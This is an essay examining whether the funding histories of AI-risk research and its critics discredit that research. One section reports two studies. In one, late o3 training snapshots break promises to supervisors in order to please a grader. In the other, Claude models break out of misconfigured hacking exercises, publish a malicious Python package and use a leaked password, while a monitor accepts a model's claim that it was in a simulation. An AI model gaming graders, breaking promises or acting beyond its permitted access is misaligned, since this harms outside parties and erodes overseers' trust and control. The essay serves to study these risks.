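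Alexander also points out that the executives were worried before they had companies to promote. In 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he was debating the danger with Yudkowsky. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machines were probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

This is strong evidence against the claim that executives made the fear up. It is weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril's claim, which requires only that they found an old belief useful. A person can believe something for ten years and then start repeating it to senators because it has become useful. Altman's 2015 statement contains a hint of this, since he hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he was about to start a company. But Kayser-Bril's claim explains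 only why executives talk about the danger so much. It doesn't explain why Hinton or Kokotajlo believe in it, and neither gains from OpenAI's success by saying so.

The three versions also predict different things, which makes it possible to check them.

| Version of the charge | What we would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings are hype for the product | Those who profit from AI mostly warn about it | Some do, while LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz play the danger down |
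| Warnings distract from present harms | Laws on present harms fail | The EU passed its AI Act, though Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed to water it down |
| Warnings win rules that shut out competitors | Large companies campaign for strict rules | OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz started a fund of over $100 million that opposes much AI regulation |

None of the versions fits well, and the last fits worst. The AI Act is also an awkward case for the distraction theory. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them when talk of extinction was loudest, and the Act's preamble mentions problems of control. If the talk was meant to protect the companies, it seems to have added to their legal duties in this case.

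The moratorium fits better, but less neatly than Kayser-Bril suggests. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed the call for it, so they broke no promise by carrying on. Musk had signed, and he announced his own AI company within months. A six-month pause for the leaders would have helped someone starting late. A critic could investigate that benefit to one person much more easily than a benefit to "the industry", whose members want different things.

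The functional claim is hardest to defend when people use AI-risk arguments to demand a complete stop. In 2023 Yudkowsky used the AI-risk argument in *Time* magazine to call for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by Hinton and Bengio, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Such a ban would forbid what OpenAI says it exists to build.

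A critic could answer that nobody expects such a ban to pass and that, in the meantime, the demand for one is free advertising. That may be true, but then warnings help the industry whether lawmakers act on them or ignore them, and reassurance would presumably help it too. A claim that fits every outcome can't explain why this one occurred. The critic could make the claim testable by naming an outcome that would count against it, such as companies continuing to warn after a warning had led to a law that cost them billions.

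Elster would expect many of these schemes to fail even if they existed. He argued that beliefs that come from an interest often serve it badly, because people who bend their view of the world to suit themselves make mistakes and others see through them. One of his examples is George Fitzhugh, whose 1857 defence of American slavery may have done the cause more harm than good. Alexander makes the same point more bluntly, saying the plots would be "incredibly dumb". An executive could still have tried one.

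### What our ideas do, and what could replace them

Srinivasan doubts that genealogies often destroy a belief's justification. She imagines a critic telling her that she is a feminist only because of her left-wing education, and that another education would have given her other views. She would answer that she thought about women's experience, including her own, and didn't simply absorb what she was taught. The critic would say that this answer takes feminism for granted. Srinivasan sees no neutral way to settle who has described her method correctly, because each description depends on whether the speaker thinks feminism is true. The same stalemate is familiar in disputes about AI, where a critic says that a researcher fears AI because she joined effective altruism at university, and the researcher replies that she followed the argument.

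She thinks some genealogies have a different purpose, which is to show what our ideas do. Her example is the historian Samuel Moyn, who traced the rise of human rights to the 1970s and argued that the idea helped to legitimise Western interventions. He also argued that, by concentrating on whether people have enough, it left room for inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame justice or love for not having done enough. Srinivasan replies that Moyn isn't blaming human rights for anything. He is explaining why powerful people found the idea so useful, and readers can accept this and still believe that torture violates a human right. (By her own footnote, Moyn also needs a mechanism to turn usefulness into an explanation.)

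Knowing what an idea does, and that particular people brought it into use, may help others to change it. Srinivasan calls this worldmaking, meaning changing the world by changing how people represent it. Feminists did it when they persuaded people that rape can happen within marriage, which the law had treated as impossible. She warns that it often fails, because the people who benefit from the old way of talking have to accept the new one, and they may find a way to benefit from that too.

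People who feared losing control of AI also did some worldmaking. Kayser-Bril notes that an American government document on AI from 2016 and a European one from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks. By the autumn of 2023, von der Leyen was talking about extinction. He thinks this was a change for the worse, while others think officials had finally noticed the main danger, but both can agree that particular people brought the change about. Others could likewise change the idea of an AI race by persuading officials to think of AI as more like electricity, as Chinese planners apparently do. They could also insist that "AI safety" covers harms such as a program cutting off a family's benefits.

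This kind of criticism mainly applies to two of the five things a funding history might discredit, the choice of what to research and the policies that people base on the argument. If Crary is right about the donors, that is a reason to fund other work, and if Transformer is right about the race, that is a reason to reconsider the chip controls. The criticism discredits a witness only when someone can show that the witness says what is useful and not what they believe. Alexander's evidence makes that difficult to show for Amodei and nearly impossible for Kokotajlo. The criticism does not discredit the argument unless the critic finds an error in one of its steps.

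Ideology critique also doesn't make the claim that AI could escape human control less likely to be true, and the charge about China may make it more likely. If fear of AI did help start a race, companies and governments will probably take fewer precautions in their hurry, which increases the danger.

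## Does the origin still matter when the evidence is new?

Suppose a historian proved that military patronage had introduced a mistake into the AI-risk argument in 1964. The mistake would still matter only if it had reached people who believe in AI risk today. It could have reached them through an old premise, concept or institution, and a critic would need different evidence for each.

People may still be using a premise that nobody has rechecked. To show this, a critic would trace the citations in a recent paper back through authors who each relied on an earlier one, to a bare assertion. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is the obvious candidate, since he never estimated the ratio it depends on. The premise's origin stops mattering once someone tests the premise in a way that could have exposed a mistake, but not when another author merely finds it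 plausible.

A concept is harder to notice than a premise because it influences which questions people think to ask. O'Sullivan believes RAND passed on a concept of intelligence as pure calculation. If he is right, a careful researcher today could still be measuring the wrong thing. A critic would need to show that researchers cannot state their results without the concept, or that people who start from a different concept get different results from the same machines. If a result still holds when restated in plainer terms, it does not depend on the concept.

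An institution may also keep rewarding certain conclusions after its founders die. To show this, a critic needs records of hiring, grants and refusals that connect the old patron to the present staff. New sponsors and questions weaken that connection. RAND, which now studies the risks of advanced AI, is the institution to examine.

### Testing a machine's docility

Good had no ultraintelligent machine to examine, so he could only add the condition that it be "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Researchers in 2026 have capable AI systems and can test whether those systems do what people intend.

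One experiment concerns reinforcement learning with an automatic grader that scores the model's work. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever the grader rewards will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them:

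1. They took snapshots from early and late in one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, a run that included no safety training.
2. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained both on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round.
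3. They gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between finishing the task and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

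Both copies were trained on documents about honesty, so the topic alone can't explain the gap. But Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the documents might have changed the copies in ways nobody checked. They also had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, so a negative result from it is hard to interpret. The results were uneven when they tried it on two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. On one set of short tasks, the tendency to favour the grader over the user rose from 29 to 83 points in one model but only from 0 to 7 in the other.

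The researchers work at OpenAI, which built o3, and at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. They name no funder in their acknowledgements. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that the organisation generally asks clients to pay a fair market rate, and refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome. Apollo Research (2026) then announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and setting up a team to sell products for monitoring AI agents. A finding that models please their graders is good for that business, but less obviously good for OpenAI. Readers should keep both interests in mind, but neither involves the Air Force.

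The other evidence comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because someone had set up the exercises wrongly. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database.

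Throughout the incident, the model's written reasoning mostly described its surroundings as a simulation. To test whether the model could have recognized real systems from the evidence, Anthropic's researchers showed each piece on its own to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79 percent of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in about 1 percent of its actions.

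The researchers also replayed the incident with altered evidence. In replays that began just before the model committed to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real increased how often the model wrote that it might be, from about 11 percent of replays to 88 percent. The model still went on acting outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time either way. Telling it outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

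These numbers are the closest thing yet to a measure of docility, and they are not reassuring. They support the first of the five steps, that it is hard to get a machine to do what people mean, but give much less support to the step about machines resisting shutdown. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. One of the other models stopped after identifying its target as real, though replays suggest that this was partly luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5.

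Anthropic produced this evidence about its own product, using exercises it had earlier said came from a contractor called Irregular. Its interests are mixed, because the incidents were embarrassing but the assessment supports its call for a coordinated slowdown. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the first disclosure reflected real worry or was marketing. If it was marketing, the September account is hard to explain, because in it Anthropic withdrew its July description of the incidents as closer to operational failures and called the models' behaviour misaligned.

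A company can also mislead people by publishing a few cases out of many. Anthropic addressed this by searching about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding any further cases as bad as the four. Outsiders cannot repeat the search, and using Claude to look for Claude's misconduct has a known weakness, since one of the company's monitoring programs accepted Mythos 5's story about a simulation. But Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript and has agreed to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that assesses whether developers could lose control of their models.

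There is also some separate evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK government's AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own test, in which the model was deliberately given internet access.

Neither finding depends on Good having been right about anything. A critic who traced the whole idea of a dangerous machine to a mistake in 1965 would still have to explain why the late o3 snapshot broke 87 percent of its promises under one belief and 9 percent under the other. The old ideas may well have influenced which experiment Højmark and colleagues chose to run, but they could have affected the two copies' behaviour only through the documents, which anyone can criticise.

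### What 81 papers took for granted

Much of the academic writing on AI risk is less careful than this. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 for work on existential risk from AI. They narrowed the 233 entries they found to 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the three researchers. They examined how the papers defined AI, how they estimated dates and probabilities, and whether they discussed the conditions AI depends on, such as chips, money and politics.

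The papers contain a lot of assertion. Many describe AI as a rival to humanity and measure its progress by its wins at games such as chess. A good number link loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, usually without explaining how that would happen. Estimates of probabilities and thresholds are common. One paper speculates that progress with language models could reduce the chance of a catastrophe to about 0.05 percent, and another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none of the papers discuss infrastructure, investment or regulation.

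This is the best evidence so far that the premise was inherited. One of the papers calls the growth of machine intelligence after a certain point an "inexorable process", which restates Good's "unquestionably". The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few exceptions in the collection, disputes the ratio that Good left out, arguing that such growth would run into physical limits and that research is becoming less productive. Bareis and colleagues show that many writers haven't supported the premise, but they did not trace where each writer got it. The lack of support is a fair complaint whether the premise came from a defence consultant, a novel or the writer's own imagination.

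Their evidence about an inherited concept is harder to use against the AI-risk argument. Swoboda and colleagues' five steps don't involve consciousness, so a critic can remove it from the literature without weakening the argument. The rivalry between people and machines matters more, because in the last step a machine outplans its operators. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which doesn't involve a contest with humans or a single scale of intelligence.

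The review covers only papers in two databases up to September 2024, so it could not include either of the 2026 findings. It also leaves out preprints and company reports, where much of the experimental work appears. Bareis and colleagues seldom say how many of the 81 papers make a given mistake. They name the investor Marc Andreessen among people whose political connections helped put existential risk at the centre of American policy, although his firm campaigned against California's bill on catastrophic risks. The German research ministry paid for their work, and readers can check the public list of papers for any sign that this mattered.

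The experiments and the review mostly concern different parts of the argument. The experiments challenge the view that AI systems will do what their makers intend. But the promise-breaking and the malicious package don't answer Thorstad's objections to the claim that self-improving machines will leave people behind within months. An old mistake is therefore most likely to have survived in the step about rapid self-improvement. People have begun looking at new evidence on that step too. In November 2026, METR published a review of the claims about automated AI research in Anthropic's latest risk report.

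### Who pays now

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) first supported RAND's work in this area with a gift of $5.5 million. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023. The foundation gave $2.5 million more in 2024 and later gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, bringing the total to $24.5 million. It made all four gifts under its programme on risks from advanced AI and let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend them. Some of the money went to a training programme in technology policy, a centre for the study of China and a fund for research that policymakers might need.

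Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran the Singularity Institute, led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance and recommended at least three of the four grants. A critic can point to these grants, with their dates and amounts, as an example of a concern about AI spreading from a small circle into an established institution.

RAND still depends on the military. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of government contractors, lists $171 million in defence revenue for RAND, out of $263 million. RAND's *About NSRD* lists the Office of the Secretary of War, the Joint Staff and the Navy among the sponsors of its national security research. Someone could therefore argue that RAND's AI-risk work is a late product of the same patronage that paid for its nuclear strategists.

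The evidence suggests that RAND's recent work on AI risk owes more to its newer funding than to its Cold War origins. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine what it studies, and its *How We're Funded* says that philanthropy lets it take on questions that are too big, complex or new for its clients. Its forecasters worried about jobs in 1964, when it had military sponsors, whereas in 2023 a donor who feared losing control of AI gave RAND millions under a president who had researched existential risk at Oxford. RAND's long experience of advising governments may well have attracted the donor, and its name gives the work authority. RAND owes that reputation to the Cold War, but it did not inherit a doctrine about machines along with it.

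Other organisations in the field rely on the same donor more heavily. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, lists its donations in *Financial Transparency*. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, publishes a similar list, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names that research group's main backers. The table compares them with METR.

| Organisation | Support it has disclosed |
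|---|---|
| MATS | About $20 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation |
| Epoch AI | About $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million in commitments in 2025, with Coefficient Giving among the main funders |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, from many donors |

The funding for MATS may matter most in the long run. In Holman and Bruner's model, a funder changed a field largely by affecting whom newcomers learned from, and many newcomers to AI safety learn to do research at MATS. Funding the program could make their views more alike even if nobody at the foundation ever comments on a result.

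METR is a harder case. It takes no money from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to such gifts within limits, so the current policy is stricter. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute.

In September 2026 a writer named Kevin Bass accused METR of depending on Anthropic. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, he argued that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help fund the foundations that support METR, which then assesses Anthropic. Protos did not verify this claim. METR's list of donors names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds without naming their donors. The shares do exist, and Protos cites a Forbes estimate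 that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had donated up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic to a non-profit, a stake that could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the stake.

Even so, the arrangement is uncomfortable, because the donors behind much AI-risk research have more to give away if Anthropic prospers. There are also family ties. METR's older disclosure, *Holden Karnofsky*, lists as an unpaid adviser a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president. None of this shows that anyone softened or exaggerated a finding, and these ties don't clearly give anyone a reason to raise alarm. An Anthropic shareholder might want the public to think its models are powerful, but would hardly want the public to think they break into other companies.

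METR also depends on the companies for access. They give it free use of their models, and four of them let it test unreleased systems for its first report on risks at several leading companies. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could then approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. An evaluator that displeased a company might lose this access, and a list of the evaluator's donors would not reveal that pressure.

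### How many opinions?

If most of the experts who warn about AI share a donor, their agreement is weaker evidence than you would expect from their number. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why in a 2001 paper about how an ordinary person can decide which experts to trust. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. They would agree with him just as readily if he were wrong, so someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers.

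Goldman held that a second expert's agreement adds evidence as long as she would have been less likely to agree if the first had been wrong, so the two need not be completely independent. Suppose the second expert in the earlier example copies the first expert half the time and thinks for herself otherwise. Her agreement then raises the claim's probability from 31 percent to 40, compared with 64 if she always thought for herself. A shared donor makes copying more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so agreement among one foundation's grantees counts as more than one independent opinion but fewer than the number of grantees.

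A survey of AI researchers in general should help, because most of them don't work on AI risk. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Several papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed still cite 2061, the estimate from an earlier round. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

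The published results do not sort respondents by funder, so they don't show how many have no tie to Coefficient Giving. Probably most have none, since ordinary AI research is funded by companies, universities and governments. That makes the survey better evidence of worry outside the donors' circle than any list of grantees. But only about 15 percent of those invited replied, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Open Philanthropy has also supported AI Impacts, and a funder can help decide what a survey asks even though it can't dictate the answers. Many respondents have no special knowledge of whether people could control advanced machines, and may have taken their view from Hinton or Bengio. If so, their agreement adds little evidence, like that of the followers of Goldman's guru. The survey also predates both of the 2026 findings.

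The experiments suffer less from this problem. Højmark and colleagues tested OpenAI's models, Anthropic investigated its own, and the UK government ran a separate test. The field is small (Højmark and colleagues thank a METR employee for comments), but a shared friend or donor can't easily make two companies' models misbehave. Such a connection could still affect which misbehaviour researchers look for and how they describe it.

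For anyone deciding whom to trust in 2026, the current funding matters much more than the Cold War funding. Today's donors and companies can still influence who gets trained, which models outsiders may test and which results the public sees. The Institute for Defense Analyses can no longer influence Good's work. His employment there is still a reason to recheck the ratio he never estimated, though it needed checking anyway. A critic would learn more than the Cold War funding can show by asking Coefficient Giving which grants it declined to renew, and the AI companies which test results they kept METR from publishing.

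## What happens when the critics' own histories are put to the same test?

Critics of AI and of the AI-risk argument have had funders too, and people who believe the argument sometimes point this out when its funding history is used against it. They are making a parity argument, which is that a critic's reasoning, applied consistently, would also discredit the critic's own views. To judge it fairly, we have to ask who was paying the critics at the time and whether any document connects the money with their conclusions, as we did for Good.

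### Dreyfus at RAND

In the early 1960s Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT, where students told him that computers had made his subject obsolete. According to Brey (2001), they had heard that Minsky's laboratory was on the way to building a machine that could know and perceive on its own. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant to assess its work on AI. That meant assessing Newell and Simon. In a later essay, the Dreyfus brothers recalled that Newell and Simon were working at RAND in 1955 when they concluded that a computer's strings of bits could stand for anything in the real world.

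In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared the field's record with its founders' promises. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus reported that the chess program Simon wrote with Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. He also traced a computer's geometry proof back to Pappus, around 300 AD, though one admirer had thought mathematicians had missed it for 2,000 years.

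His explanation was that people think in ways no digital program could. They stay vaguely aware of things at the edge of their attention, pick out what is essential, and tolerate ambiguity. He thought progress on tasks requiring these abilities would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer. He was wrong about that, since today's language models run on digital computers and handle ambiguous sentences well. But he was right that the field had promised far more than it delivered. *AI prediction case study 2*, a post based on a paper by Kaj Sotala, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and a colleague, judges him by his predictions, which readers can also do without knowing who employed him.

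A footnote in Dreyfus's paper traces it to an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, though accounts of the affair often date his visit to the summer of 1965. RAND issued the paper in December 1965, sixteen months after the talk, partly because Paul Armer held it back. According to McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, Armer had hired Dreyfus expecting an impartial critic and got a scathing attack. He eventually decided that disliking the paper's conclusion was "no reason not to publish it". Simon said he resented seeing RAND's name attached to "that garbage".

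RAND paid Dreyfus. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the book that grew out of the paper, he thanked RAND, the National Science Foundation and the American Council of Learned Societies for supporting various stages of his work. It is harder to tell which of RAND's sponsors paid, because the paper doesn't name a contract. It belongs to a series that RAND reproduced "as a courtesy to members of its staff", with a notice that the views were the author's and not those of RAND or its sponsors. But some of the money was probably military, since the Air Force was RAND's main sponsor and *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), a history of RAND's work for the Air Force, has a chapter on computing.

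This evidence is stronger than the evidence about Good. Each man worked for a defence institute, but RAND also asked Dreyfus to assess AI, and nobody has shown that Good's employer asked him for a similar assessment. A hostile historian could even suggest that officials wanted an excuse to stop funding AI, which Dreyfus's paper would have given them. By Dreyfus's count, five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and in 1966 a committee advising the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation concluded that there was no foreseeable prospect of useful machine translation.

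This story conflicts with Armer's decision to hold the paper back, which he would not have done if he had ordered it for its conclusion. Prasad and Schneider write that RAND's researchers believed they could work properly only if they were independent of the Air Force and its conventional wisdom. This belief in independence is a more likely reason for RAND to have published an attack on its own people.

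Dreyfus's opponents also had military money. Papert wrote his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), at MIT's Project MAC, a computing project that ARPA funded. Anyone who distrusts military money would therefore have to distrust both men, and would learn nothing about whether computers could play chess. Computers could play chess by then, and an MIT program had beaten Dreyfus in 1967. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, took a better approach in his preface to Dreyfus's book. He warned that "Dreyfus clearly is not neutral", and asked AI researchers to use what Dreyfus had got right and correct his mistakes in public.

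### Weizenbaum and speech recognition

Joseph Weizenbaum's connection with the Pentagon is easier to document. He developed ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, as part of Project MAC, and he acknowledged ARPA's support in his 1966 article about it. People's readiness to confide in the program disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that even if AI proves possible, people should never leave important decisions to computers, because computers lack compassion and wisdom. MIT still employed him while he worked on the book, though he spent part of that time on leave at Stanford and Harvard.

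Weizenbaum himself asked in the book why the Pentagon was funding work on speech recognition, and reported that the Navy hoped to control its ships by voice. He suspected that the same programs would make it much easier for governments to monitor telephone calls. He was using the sponsor's plans as evidence of what people would do with the technology, which is reasonable, since sponsors usually mean to use what they pay for. He did not suggest that ARPA's funding would make the programs any worse at recognising speech.

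### An engineer of the atomic bomb

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) treat modern methods of judging dangerous technology as a Cold War inheritance worth protecting. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They trace these methods to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, and they acknowledge that he worked on the Manhattan Project, helped to develop the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and thought President Truman was right to use atomic weapons.

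Khlaaf and West value Starr's division of work, in which experts estimate how likely a technology is to kill people and, in a democracy, the public's representatives decide how much of that risk is acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people and a design target of one for every 100 million. (The passage they quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is ten times too high.) They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means using engineers' terms such as "safety case" without the requirements that used to come with them. They also think these organisations are setting risk limits on society's behalf, using a supposed arms race and speculative catastrophes as the excuse.

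Khlaaf and West defend Starr's method by explaining what it requires and who gets to decide. They don't rely on the principle that a military past discredits an idea. If it did, their argument would fail, because Starr's work on weapons was much more direct than Good's. Their paper is awkward only for a reader who also accepts O'Sullivan's suspicion of what RAND passed on. That reader needs a reason other than Cold War origin to call one legacy tainted and the other sound.

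Starr's next job is a better reason for caution. He went to Atomics International, which was trying to build a nuclear power business, so he had a stake in how much risk the public would accept from reactors. Readers can't check a limit on acceptable risk the way they would check a proof, because it depends on how people weigh deaths against electricity. Starr would presumably have answered that this is why the public should decide.

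Starr's method may not favour the critics anyway. If someone estimates a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, each person's risk of dying that way is about 1 in 1,000 per year, which is ten times Starr's upper limit. Even a 0.1 percent estimate would reach the limit. Khlaaf and West would object that nobody can support such a figure. They may be right, but who employed Starr in 1945 has no bearing on that disagreement about evidence.

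### Who paid for critical theory

Ideology critique owes much to the Frankfurt School, a group of mostly Marxist philosophers and social scientists who began working together in Germany in the 1920s. A grain merchant's fortune paid for their institute. Herbert Marcuse, a member of the group, spent much of the Second World War analysing Nazi Germany for the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA, and then worked for the State Department until 1951. In *One-Dimensional Man*, his 1964 attack on American consumer society, he thanked four bodies for grants, including the Rockefeller Foundation and the American Council of Learned Societies, which also supported Dreyfus.

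The philosopher Gabriel Rockhill draws on histories like this in *Who Paid the Pipers of Western Marxism?* (2025). He argues that American foundations and government agencies promoted Marxists who criticised the Soviet Union and posed little threat to capitalism, at the expense of those who supported socialist governments. This resembles Holman and Bruner's industrial selection, since the funders could have done it without changing anyone's mind. Some of the background is well documented. In the 1960s journalists revealed that the CIA had secretly funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which supported magazines for anti-communist intellectuals, many of them on the left.

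Marcuse's defenders have good answers. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies when he was analysing Nazi Germany, so that work is no evidence that he served anti-communism. His best-known book attacked the society whose foundations had supported him. People also had reasons other than grants to criticise the Soviet Union, such as its labour camps. To show that the foundations favoured certain views, a historian would also need to know whom they turned down and why. Even a complete funding record would not settle whether Marcuse was right that consumer comforts reconcile people to domination.

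Rockhill's own publisher grew out of *Monthly Review*, a socialist magazine that started in 1949 with money the literary critic F. O. Matthiessen had inherited. An opponent could write the same kind of funding history about that publisher.

### Money for AI ethics

Many critics of the AI-risk argument want more focus on the harm AI does now, and researchers who study that harm also have sponsors with their own interests. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. Among computer scientists at four leading universities, more than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. The same was true of the smaller group who had written about AI ethics.

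They counted funding but did not measure whether it made anyone's conclusions more favorable to the companies, so this is weaker evidence than the studies of passive smoking or drug trials. Gebru's case is more informative about what a company may do. Google employed her until December 2020. She says it fired her over a paper on the dangers of large language models, while Google said she had resigned. If her account is right, she resembles Winkle, the heart researcher whose contracts drug companies cancelled, and the researchers to worry about are those who remained.

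Gebru then founded an institute with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. In November 2023 ten foundations, both of these among them, promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, which is comparable to what Open Philanthropy has spent on AI safety research. The donors presumably think AI's present harms are serious, so their grantees are no more representative of expert opinion than Moskovitz's. AI Now has a similar history, since its two founders were working at Google and Microsoft when they set it up.

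### What a parity argument can prove

If military funding were reason enough to distrust work, we would have to distrust Dreyfus, Weizenbaum and Starr, as well as the physics of global warming and the physics behind computers. According to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Department of Defense funded about 25 percent of transistor research at Bell Laboratories in the 1950s. Egeland thinks a satisfactory debunking account must undermine the beliefs it targets while leaving unrelated ones alone, and distrusting all military-funded work falls far short of that standard.

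A parity argument can therefore force a critic to abandon the principle or narrow it. It can also expose historians who look for funders only behind their opponents. Matias at least applied the test to himself when he admitted that his own proposals were a financial argument.

The funding-history test would discredit many other arguments too, including the critics' own, so it shouldn't count against the AI-risk argument. But the AI-risk argument may still be wrong for other reasons.

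In the earlier example, an independent expert's denial lowered a claim's probability from 10 percent to below 3. If the expert turns out to be a paid advocate who would have denied the claim anyway, the listener should return to 10 percent. So discrediting a critic can make the AI-risk argument more credible, but only by undoing the effect of the critic's testimony. If the critic gave a reason that readers can check, such as a limit on self-improvement, that reason still counts against the argument.

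Used alone, a parity argument changes the subject. If someone asks an AI safety researcher whether Coefficient Giving's money affected her results, and she replies that the Ford Foundation pays her critics, her reply is true but doesn't answer the question. The two sides' positions may also differ. RAND published a conclusion that Armer disliked, whereas a foundation that pays for alarming research and gets alarming results is hearing what it expected. Anyone who wants to treat the cases alike has to compare what each funder wanted, which a parity argument alone doesn't do.

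### Mannheim's problem

The sociologist Karl Mannheim faced a more general form of the difficulty in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). Marxists explained their opponents' ideas by the opponents' class. Mannheim thought the same kind of explanation should apply to Marxists and to the sociologists who study them, since they also have a place in society. But if everyone's view of society reflects their position in it, then so does Mannheim's, and someone in a different position may wonder why they should accept it.

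One of his answers was that intellectuals come from many classes and encounter one another's views through education, so they are less tied to a single position and can combine partial views into a wider one. This conclusion is suspiciously convenient for an intellectual. RAND also employed highly educated people from different backgrounds, but few of its critics think this freed it from the Air Force's outlook.

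His other, better answer was that finding out where a belief came from does not refute it but may show how far it holds, much as knowing where a photographer stood helps us work out what is missing from the picture. On this view, knowing that the oceanographers Oreskes studied worked for the Navy is a reason to look for gaps in what they knew about whales, but not to throw out their maps of the sea floor.

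In 1976 the sociologist David Bloor proposed that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes, and should explain their own beliefs this way too. He argued that this is self-refuting only if having a social cause makes a belief false or unjustified, and he denied that it does. A critic who relies on this defence can't discredit the AI-risk argument just by showing that funding helped to spread it. The critic has to show what was wrong with that funding.

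### Principles that undermine themselves

Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, makes a similar charge against philosophers who use the origins of philosophical judgements to cast doubt on them. She examines five versions of the argument and finds that each relies on a disputed principle about knowledge or justification. The version she considers most promising runs roughly as follows:

1. The history of our judgements is strong evidence that we could easily have reached the opposite ones by a similar method, and nothing else we know answers that evidence.
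2. Whenever we have evidence like this about a judgement, we should abandon it.

Conclusion: we should abandon these judgements.

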